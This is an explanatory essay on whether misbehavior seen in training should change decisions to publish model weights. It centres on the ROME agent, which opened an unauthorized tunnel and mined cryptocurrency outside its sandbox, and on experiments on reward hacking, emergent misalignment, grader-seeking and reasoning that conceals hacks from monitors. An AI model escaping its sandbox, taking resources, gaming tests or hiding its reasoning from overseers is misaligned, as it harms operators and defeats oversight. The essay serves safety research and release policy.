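# Should misbehavior seen during development change decisions about releasing model weights?

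## What a developer decides when it publishes weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the developers that have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

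Developers sometimes see a model cheat on its tasks or reach beyond the environment meant to contain it before release. For example, ROME, a model for carrying out software tasks, opened a connection to an outside machine during its training. The developer of a closed model can act on such an episode before or after launch, but one that plans to publish weights has to decide beforehand because it cannot take them back. It can tell the public what happened, delay the release, or widen access in steps.

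### How training produces the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small processing units that pass numbers to each other. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and the algorithm adjusts it toward whatever earns a higher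 score. The score can come from people who rate the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

Developers alternate between these later stages and testing until the model meets their specification. If a model misbehaves partway through this process, the weights the developer eventually publishes may have had weeks of further training. That training may have removed the fault, left it in place, or only taught the model not to show it.

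Outsiders can seldom find out what went wrong in a model's training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many releases called "open source" withhold the training data or the full code. People can use and modify such a model, but they cannot rerun its training to look for the cause, so they depend on the developer's account.

### What a downloader can do that a customer cannot

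Users reach a hosted model through its provider. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the provider can monitor requests, limit how many a customer sends, and block anyone at any time. The provider can also filter inputs and outputs.

None of this binds someone who downloads the weights. The filters are separate software, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. Safeguards inside the weights, chiefly the trained habit of refusing harmful requests, are a little harder to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Casper and colleagues also found that when other teams attacked the best protections against such tampering, the protections withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial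 fine-tuning, which is further training meant to strip out safeguards.

Hardware costs somewhat limit who can run a model after its weights are published. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight top-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. But people can rent such machines by the hour, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

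The most important difference between closed and open models is that a developer can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a fault after release, but cannot recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not roll back in this way. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters casual users, but other people keep the copies they have already downloaded. A corrected version helps only those who install it. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has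 said much the same of his own company's models. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Researchers need them to study a model's inner workings, hospitals and firms can run a downloaded model without sending private data to anyone, and small language communities can adapt one for themselves when a large company would not.

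### Four kinds of development incident

A development incident is a case, observed before release, in which a model did something its developers had not asked for and would not have allowed. These incidents differ a good deal in what can be inferred from them about the finished model.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so a badly designed score can teach a model to do this. An incident may therefore be as much evidence about the scoring as about the model.

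In other incidents, a model reaches files, networks or machines outside its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which a developer trains or tests it. ROME's outside connection is one example. The model may have used outside resources because they helped with its task, without having escape as a goal.

A model can also deceive its testers by hiding what it did, giving a false account of it, or behaving well only when it recognizes a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Such an incident counts against the model and also weakens the evidence from every other test the developer has run.

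The last group consists of harmful acts in tests where the developer had deliberately lowered the safeguards, such as by switching off refusals to see what the model would do without them. These acts matter for a decision to publish weights because any competent person who downloads the weights can put the model in the same state. If the model is closed, the developer can fairly say that customers will never encounter it in that state.

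None of the four establishes that a model has a lasting hostile aim. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, lists loophole-seeking, concealment and breaking one instruction to satisfy another among the worst cases on record. It places lasting hostile aims in a category beyond these and finds that studies have not shown them in deployed frontier models.

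### Misbehavior is not the same as dangerous capability

Most release policies concern dangerous capability, which is what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm, such as helping to make a pathogen or break into a network, rather than misbehavior, which is what a model tends to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found capability thresholds in nine. In its table of the threats each policy covers, only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control, the developers' terms for risks from a model acting against its overseers' intentions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to define their risk tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities, meaning tendencies. According to CSET, a policy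 research center at Georgetown University, the code does tell developers to examine propensities at the earlier step of identifying risks.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model for writing code, shows the effect on an actual release. Meta tested the model's skill at hacking and its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, found it roughly level with or below three existing open-weight models, and released it on that ground. It also did preliminary tests of the model's tendencies, including one with 1,000 scenarios that pressed the model to contradict what it knew. In the cases where the testers could establish what it knew, its final answers were honest about 45 percent of the time, against 87 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Meta called its model's undesirable tendencies comparable to those of most open models and promised to work on honesty.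 It also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction and saw nothing of concern, but left out the results because it thought the research too immature to interpret. Meta was candid about this, but it means that tendencies had little chance of changing the release decision.

A more deliberate omission appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse than closed release does. That reason may hold for how often a model misbehaves, but it is harder to accept for how long the misbehavior lasts. As the framework itself notes, flaws in a widely used open model, including an ability to game monitoring,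 pass into the products built on it, and no host can push a fix to all of them. The framework does later include loss of control among the red lines that should suspend a release.

The two concerns call for different tests because they involve different kinds of users. Someone with malicious plans can train a tendency in or out, and cares mainly about the most the model can do. An honest user runs the model as released and gets whatever tendencies it already has. A single incident can be relevant to both concerns. For example, a model that breaks out of its sandbox has shown both a tendency to ignore limits and the ability to find a security hole.

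### Disclosure, delay and staged access

Disclosure means telling people about the incident, normally in the model card or in a longer safety report. The model card is published with the model and states its uses, limits and test results, while the safety report gives the developer's risk tests and its reasons for release. Once the weights are out, only the people who run the model can watch it. If they know about the misbehavior, they can guard against it, for example by denying the model network access, but a warning does nothing to stop a malicious user. Tse and colleagues treat documentation as a baseline even for models in their green zone, where full release is acceptable.

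Delay gives the developer time to find the cause, retrain and test again. Tse and colleagues reserve delay for their red zone, where the developer suspends release until it has re-evaluated the model. They also ask for new tests after any material change in training data or later training, and a repair made in response to an incident is such a change. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, argues in its policy statement *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a model held back today may also become less risky as the defenses around it improve.

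With staged access, a developer opens a model to more people in steps, while it can still reverse course. Casper and colleagues value this approach because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards before full release. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that starts with hosted access for a few users, moves to monitored public access, and may end with downloadable weights. It places hosted fine-tuning between hosted use and download. At that stage, customers retrain a model on the provider's machines, and the provider can still cut them off. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened hosted access, and it released the weights after the safety evaluations.

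Z.AI gave misuse as its reason for the stages, and Thinking Machines also writes mostly about giving defenders a head start. Stages designed to counter misuse may miss misbehavior, which tends to appear when a model works for a long time with real tools. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet said what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

### A decision with invented numbers

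Some arithmetic shows how an incident bears on the choice. Every number in it is invented. Suppose a model brings a benefit *b* of 1 unit a month and, if it has a serious fault, does harm *h* of 10 units a month. Both figures count what happens to everyone, the developer included. The model stays useful for 18 months, and *p* is the chance that it is faulty. If the developer publishes the weights, the benefit and any harm run for the whole period:

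expected value = 18*b* − 18*ph* = 18 − 180*p*

Open release has a net benefit only if *p* is below *b*/*h*, which is 10 percent here. At 5 percent, the net benefit is 18 − 9 = +9. If an incident raises *p* to 20 percent, it falls to 18 − 36 = −18, and the developer would do better to publish nothing.

Now let the developer keep the weights, and suppose that a fault comes to light after one month and the developer withdraws the model. A faulty model then costs 9 units instead of 162. The same incident lowers the expected value by about 4 units, where it took 27 from the open release. (The comparison flatters the closed model, since it gives both the same *b* and leaves out whatever openness adds.)

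Delaying publication to run a test changes the calculation again. Suppose the test takes a month, catches 80 percent of faults and raises no false alarms, and the developer publishes only after a clean result. If *p* is 20 percent, then out of 100 such models, all 80 sound ones pass, and so do 4 of the 20 faulty ones. The chance of a fault after a clean result is therefore 4 in 84, or about 4.8 percent. If 17 useful months remain and the models that fail the test bring no gain or loss, the whole plan has a net value of about +7.5.

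| Plan | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +9 | −18 |
| Keep the model closed; withdraw it after a month if faulty | +16.7 | +12.6 |
| Test for a month; publish if the result is clean | +14.6 | +7.5 |
| Host for a month; publish if no fault shows | +15.1 | +6.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

The fourth plan assumes that a month of public use reveals the same 80 percent of faults. It does better than the private test when *p* is low, because people can use the model for that month, but worse when *p* is high, because they also bear a month's harm.

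If the developer can only publish or withhold, an incident changes the decision only when it moves *p* across the threshold. A rise from 1 percent to 4 percent makes release less attractive, but the developer should still publish. A rise from 15 percent to 30 percent doesn't change the decision either, because the developer should already have been withholding the weights. The table also shows that a test this good is worth a month's delay at 5 percent, before anything has gone wrong. Skipping the test at that point only forgoes some of the expected benefit, whereas publishing without it after the incident produces an expected loss.

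If a test catches only half of all faults, a clean result leaves *p* at 11 percent, still above the threshold, so the month of testing would not change the decision. With these numbers, a test has to catch about 56 percent of faults before a clean result can justify release. Developers don't know what share of faults real tests catch. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the science of measuring capabilities and propensities is not fully mature, and the worst behavior that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. An incident in which the model deceived its testers therefore raises *p* and also lowers the share of faults that the next test will catch.

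Disclosure can reduce *h*. If a warning leads users to take precautions that halve the harm, the threshold doubles to 20 percent, and a release whose net value was −18 breaks even.

Finally, *h* must be marginal harm, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If people would suffer 8 of the 10 units anyway, from models they can already download, then *h* is 2, the threshold is 50 percent, and publishing at *p* = 20 percent nets +10.8. The benefit must also be marginal, because a model that duplicates an existing one adds little good. Meta and Thinking Machines both cited marginal risk to justify releases. Bengio and colleagues accept the idea but warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate and that small additions can compound over successive releases into a large total, even when each looks acceptable alone. Tse and colleagues therefore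 ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated growth in capability has shifted the threshold for release.

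## ROME: an incident reported in the paper and left out of the model card

ROME is a language model that works as an agent, running commands, editing files and reading the results until it finishes a software task. Teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba published its weights in January 2026. By then they knew that an agent in their training system had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency on their hardware. They described this in their research paper but not on the model's download page.

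### How the team trained ROME

ROME has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them at each step. The team further trained an existing pretrained model on about 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of code, text and recorded task attempts. The recorded attempts came from stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude and a 480-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. The team then fine-tuned the model on about a million examples and finally used reinforcement learning on roughly 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty.

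The team had guarded against reward hacking by using a separate model to look for tasks that an agent could pass without really solving them, and by uploading the test files only at scoring time so that the agent couldn't read them. These measures help prevent undeserved scores, but they do little about an agent that solves its task properly and also does something else.

### The alarms

The first warning came from outside the training process, early one morning, when a firewall managed by Alibaba Cloud, the company's hosting business, flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the team at first suspected a misconfigured firewall rule or an intruder.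 But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team saw in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

In the most striking act, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that can let outsiders past a firewall, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also diverted processors from the training run to mine cryptocurrency, which raised the run's cost and exposed the company to legal trouble. Neither act was requested or needed for any task. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes the team as saying that both took place "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox."

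The team called these acts "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Some AI safety researchers expect agents with different aims to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) interpreted ROME's behavior this way. But the team didn't say what the mining was for, and it's hard to see how cryptocurrency would help a program pass its tests.

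"Side effect" fits a more modest explanation. ROME's training rewards an episode for its final result, and the algorithm passes that credit back to earlier steps, including any useless ones an agent took on the way to a correct solution. Mining could become more frequent this way without serving any goal, although that wouldn't explain why an agent first tried it.

### A remedy without a second measurement

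The team went through its logs and sorted the problems into three categories. "Safety and security" covers harmful acts, whether the agent acts unprompted or someone tricks it. "Controllability" means staying within the limits people set, including over long tasks, and doing nothing irreversible without permission. "Trustworthiness" means that people can check what the agent did and why, which rules out hidden aims and doctored logs. The team describes a statistical analysis but gives no counts, so a reader can't tell how often the mining happened or whether the agent ever tried to hide it.

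The team then built new training tasks with traps in them. In one example, an agent editing code comes under subtle pressure to change protected system files because that would be the quickest way to finish. Some traps were in the instructions, and others were in the files the agent would read or the tools it would use. For each task, the team also produced a solution that avoided the trap, intended for the later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

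This is a sensible response, but it doesn't quite match the incident. Most of the traps imitate an attack or a temptation planted for the agent, but the team reports that the tunnel and the mining arose without either. A model could learn to refuse planted instructions and still misbehave when there are none.

The paper doesn't report whether the remedy worked. The team tested the finished model on programming, tool use and web research, and had experts compare it with other models on 100 real tasks. The experts graded whether the result worked, how it looked, the quality and structure of the code, and how well the model understood the request. None of these tests counted security violations, and the team left a more systematic study for later. The next section covers experiments on whether such behavior usually survives further training.

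A basic check was within the team's reach, since it still had the tasks and the firewall. Suppose that each episode has the same small chance *r* of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing *n* clean episodes in a row is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. If the team had run the finished model once on each of its 2,000 tasks and seen no violation, it could have put the rate below about 0.15 percent, or one episode in 670, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 clean episodes. The smaller test would have cost little next to the training itself, and even one violation would have told the team that its remedy was incomplete.

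### The release and the model card

The Block dates the paper to December 2025, with a revision in January 2026. It's unclear which version first described the incident, so outsiders may not have been able to learn of it from the paper until January. The developers knew about it either way, because they had already prepared training data in response.

An account called FutureLivingLab published the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It posted a model card before the weights were ready. In the January 12 version of that card, FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B (Coming Soon)*, the developers said the project was under final review and promised the weights shortly. They uploaded the weights almost immediately. On January 15, the file listing in FutureLivingLab's *iFlow-ROME* showed that the upload was three days old. The developers released the weights under the Apache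 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, including for profit.

ROME gave little cause for concern on the capability tests that most release policies rely on. It solved 57.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. That beat several open models of its size, but the large Qwen3-Coder model, which anyone could already download, scored 65.2 percent. A developer that considered only how much ROME added to the capabilities already available would have released it.

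The finished card, FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, has a section headed "Production-Grade Safety," where the developers describe ROME as "designed for autonomous agent execution in real environments." They say that testers rigorously red-teamed it, or attacked it to find its weaknesses, for risks such as unauthorized access and unsafe tool use, and that they built it "with deployment-grade safety guarantees in mind." All of this was already in the January 12 version. The card links to the paper but doesn't mention the incident.

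In the paper, the same team concluded from what it had seen that current models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability," and that this limits their reliable use in the real world. Someone who read only the model card would have come away with nearly the opposite impression.

The claim about red-teaming has some basis, since the team built a system for generating red-team tasks. But a buyer or programmer who reads that a developer has red-teamed a model will usually assume the model withstood attacks. The team published no results showing this. It described using the tasks to produce training material, which is weaker evidence that the model resists attacks than test results would be.

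The link to the paper barely counts as disclosure. The account of the incident begins around the fifteenth page, in a subsection on the composition of training data, where a person deciding whether to install a coding agent has little reason to look. According to the January card, usage guidelines would follow the release. They would have been a natural place for a warning, but a copy of the card from June 2026 does not include them.

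### Attention in March

Most people who heard of the incident did so about eight weeks after the weights came out. Axios reported it on March 7, The Block on March 8 and Semafor on March 9. All three drew on the paper, so their agreement adds nothing to the evidence. An entry dated March 7 in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adds nothing either. The summary in OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is labeled as AI-generated, and the explanation below it of why the case counts as an incident begins with an unrelated lawsuit over a chatbot.

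The coverage also made the incident sound a little milder than the team's account. Semafor wrote that the agent had "attempted" to start mining, that alarms went off and that ROME "was stopped." The team reported that mining did take place, and that violations recurred over several runs before anyone understood where they came from.

Few people seem to have used the model. In June, FutureLivingLab's page showed 62 downloads in the previous month. However, it also listed seven quantized versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. ROME's original files need about 62 gigabytes of memory, but a version with four bits per weight, a common choice, needs only about 16, which a good gaming computer can hold. People who have these copies might never see a later correction to the card.

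### What else could have happened

Readers soon questioned whether the model had done this. Some suspected an employee who wanted free computing power, which would explain the mining and perhaps also the tunnel, since someone working from home would need remote access. The traffic coincided with the agent's episodes, which is evidence against this explanation, but the team didn't publish how much of the time agents were running code, so readers can't judge how strong that evidence is. Agents run code most of the time during reinforcement learning. If they ran it 90 percent of the time, ten unrelated alarms would all coincide with running code in about one case in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A match with a few specific episodes, out of many running in parallel, would be far more convincing. Logs showing the agent starting the relevant steps are even better evidence, but the team described them without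 publishing them.

An outside attacker is harder to rule out. In *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud has almost no use for a tunnel into it, whereas an intruder looking for machines to mine on would want one. The reader suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. Coding agents install packages routinely, and ROME's team had drawn its tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If a malicious package was responsible, the traffic would coincide with the agent's episodes, and the logs would show the agent taking the step that triggered it, as the team reported. Another commenter thought that the agent saw the sandbox as an obstacle to its task and was looking for more resources. That is possible, but nothing in the paper supports it over the malicious package.

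A planted instruction could also explain the incident. If a file that the agent read contained an instruction to connect to some address, the agent might have obeyed it and issued the commands itself. The team ruled out task prompts that asked for tunneling or mining, but the instruction could have been in something else the agent read.

It is also unclear which model was running. The team placed its account among its methods for making training data, when stronger models were recording task attempts for ROME to learn from, and wrote that the safe solutions went into "subsequent" training. One reader concluded that the model responsible may have been one of those stronger models. However, the team's references to reinforcement learning suggest it was ROME or an early version of it. The press took it to be ROME.

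Some people also suspected that the story was invented or embellished. An employee of a company that sells AI-text detection software reported that the software classified the passage on the incident as machine-written and most of the paper as human-written. Such detectors make many mistakes, and researchers often use language models to polish their English, so this result is weak evidence of what happened on the servers.

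The team's records could settle most of this:

| Explanation | What the records would show | What it would mean for the published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model did it unprompted | The commands appear in the model's output and nowhere in what it had read | They may carry the same tendency |
| Someone planted an instruction | A file or web page that the model had read contains the order | They may be easy to manipulate |
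| A malicious package did it | The model only installed the package, whose own code made the connection | Little about the model's tendencies |
| An employee or intruder did it directly | The traffic continues when no agent is running, or the account receiving the coins belongs to a person | Nothing |
| A stronger model did it | The records of the episode name that model | Only that ROME may have learned from its recordings |

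It would also help to know how the violations were distributed. If they clustered on a few tasks, something in those tasks probably caused them. If they became more common as training went on, reinforcement learning was probably strengthening them. The team reported no clear pattern over time, which is slight evidence against a steady increase, though they may have meant only that there was no pattern by time of day.

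The paper makes a fair case that the agent's episodes set off the traffic, but a much weaker case that the idea came from the model. This uncertainty doesn't justify leaving the incident off the model card, because the developers believed their agent was responsible when they published the weights.

### What a downloader needed to know

The developers could have written a useful warning before they fully understood the behavior. They could have told users that during training an agent opened an unauthorized outside connection and mined cryptocurrency, that the developers had since trained the model on safer solutions, and that they hadn't measured whether the behavior persists. They could also have advised users to cut the agent off from the internet except for the addresses a task requires, keep passwords and keys out of its reach, and limit its computing power.

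Users would also have needed to know how the team discovered the incident. It was detected by a firewall monitoring the network from outside the sandbox, not by the team's training measurements. Many people who run a quantized copy on their own computer have no such firewall. They would have to set up their own monitoring, which they'd be unlikely to do for a model advertised as production-grade.

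Those precautions are worth taking under nearly every explanation in the table. If a malicious package caused the incident, a user's agent may install the same package from its public source. If the cause was a planted instruction, a user's agent could encounter one too, because it will also read files from strangers.

Companies deploying ROME on a larger scale would have wanted to know how many episodes there were and how many showed violations, which version of the model was running, and how the traffic got out of the sandbox. The last point matters beyond ROME's users because the team also released ROCK, its system for managing sandboxes, which FutureLivingLab describes as secure in its card. It is unclear from the account of the incident whether a weakness in ROCK let the traffic through or someone had misconfigured the network around it.

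The choice between publishing and waiting depends more on the cause. If an intruder was responsible, the team had a security problem to fix and no reason to hold back the weights. If the model was responsible, the team needed at least a clean run through the 2,000 tasks before publishing weights it could not withdraw. The team believed the model was responsible, and it published the weights without reporting such a run.

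## Experiments: does bad behavior in training survive in the finished weights?

ROME's developers reported no test of their remedy. How much that matters depends on whether bad behavior seen in training usually survives in the finished weights. If later training reliably removes it, an incident halfway through development is weak evidence about the released weights. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by deliberately training models to misbehave and, in some cases, trying to repair them.

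### From cheating on code to wider misbehavior

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about some ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to use the cheats, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault produces a range of others.

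Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights and training tasks private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rebuilt it with open models and public tasks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, a model whose makers published its whole training process, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The tasks were programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

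In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the team had already trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that did. The team also trained control models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. It then ran six tests of misbehavior on each model and averaged the results. These are some of the runs in which the model learned to cheat, with the percentage of answers that a judge model marked as misaligned:

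| Model and source of knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |

The colleague test raises the average in the first row; the other five tests average only 2.4 percent. The control model for Olmo 7B also drifted somewhat toward misbehavior without any cheating, so cheating may not explain all of the increase. The larger gpt-oss model learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but otherwise hardly changed. Neither gpt-oss model learned to cheat from the documents alone.

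The documents may also have caused some of the misbehavior directly. In Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b, they raised the misbehavior score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Golechha and colleagues concluded that training consistently produced cheating but did not consistently produce wider misbehavior. They mostly tested each model just after its cheating peaked, so their rates describe a model partway through development rather than one that a developer has finished and repaired.

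Cheating itself seems to spread more readily from one task to another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on some ways of fooling a program checker and tested them on others. The gpt-oss models used the new tricks more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked. OpenAI researchers found little wider damage in an earlier experiment, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on code, it still scored 0 percent on their main misalignment test. But a pattern of internal activity they associate with a toxic persona had become stronger, which suggests the test may have missed something.

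A developer that catches a model cheating on one kind of task should expect more cheating on similar tasks, but has much less reason to expect the model to be malicious in general.

### What later training removes and what it hides

Anthropic also gave its cheating model ordinary safety training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers to chat questions. Afterward the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested it only in conversation would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

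Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reproduced this kind of result in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then tried to repair it by training it on up to 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The repaired model gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted like Python code, which resembled the original bad training, the rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41 percent. GPT-4o without this training gave no bad answers.

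That repair removed most of the problem, but mixing good and bad examples from the start worked much less well. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding instruction, and GPT-4.1 gave them 31.2 percent of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. The mixed case is probably closer to an accident in real training, where a few bad episodes occur among many good ones.

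The cue needn't involve code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when they told it they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

So the calculation in the ROME section, where *n* clean episodes put the misbehavior rate below about 3/*n*, holds only for tasks like those in the test. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions, ten of which look like coding. A model that misbehaves on 22.3 percent of coding-style questions would pass all ten 8 percent of the time (0.777¹⁰). The repaired model, at 0.41 percent, would pass all ten 96 percent of the time. If none of the questions look like coding, both models will usually pass. Rerunning the tasks on which the incident happened is a better check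 than a general safety test, because those tasks contain whatever cues the model learned.

Anthropic found that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

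Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can leave a trigger behind. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on biographical answers that matched Adolf Hitler's life, and it then gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the training format. When training included an inoculating instruction to adopt unexpected characters in role-play, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1 percent of the time. But when the researchers repeated that instruction in testing, the rate was nearly 100 percent. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

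The side effect was weaker in training closer to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when they repeated the exact training instruction, and then 11.6 percent of the time. This may be why Anthropic had better results with inoculation. However, when Golechha et al. tried several instructions on Olmo 7B, the model framed colleagues and disrupted monitors most with the inoculating ones.

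A developer that uses inoculation prompting knows which instructions to test. People who download the weights write their own instructions, and they won't know which ones to test unless the developer publishes those used in training.

Dubiński and colleagues trained all their models on fixed examples in small experiments, so the rates they found won't apply to a commercial training run. The experiments show that a repair can pass standard tests and still be incomplete, but not how often that happens.

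### Learning what the grader wants

A model might pass its tests and still misbehave later if it has learned a strategy more general than any one cheat, such as doing whatever it expects the grader (the program that scores its answers) to reward. This is hard to detect because such a model acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards good behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, giving each copy opposite claims about what the grader rewards. If the copies then act differently, their behavior depends on what they believe about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, applied this method to successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety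 training.

In one task, the model could keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish the work. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during reinforcement learning. The team also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. On average, its behavior shifted by 86 points toward what the grader supposedly rewarded, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

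If a developer penalizes the behavior after an incident, a model like this may learn only that graders penalize it in that setting. The late o3 snapshot would look fairly honest in any test where it expected the grader to reward honesty. OpenAI has warned that a model may misbehave in use if it wrongly believes that nobody is monitoring it. When people run downloaded weights on their own machines, often nobody is actually monitoring the model.

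The o3 results come from a model without the safety training developers normally add before release, and the method implants false beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also think the tendency is specific to certain kinds of task, so a model might show it when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. The results are a reason to test a repaired model in settings where it has no sign of being graded, though they don't show that any published model behaves this way.

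### When the visible signs decrease

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which the grader could see this reasoning, so the training put pressure on the reasoning as well as the solutions. The run was not part of any production model's training, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

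According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (Cheng, 2026), the model used words associated with hacking 61 percent less often by the end of the run, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of its hacks that it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

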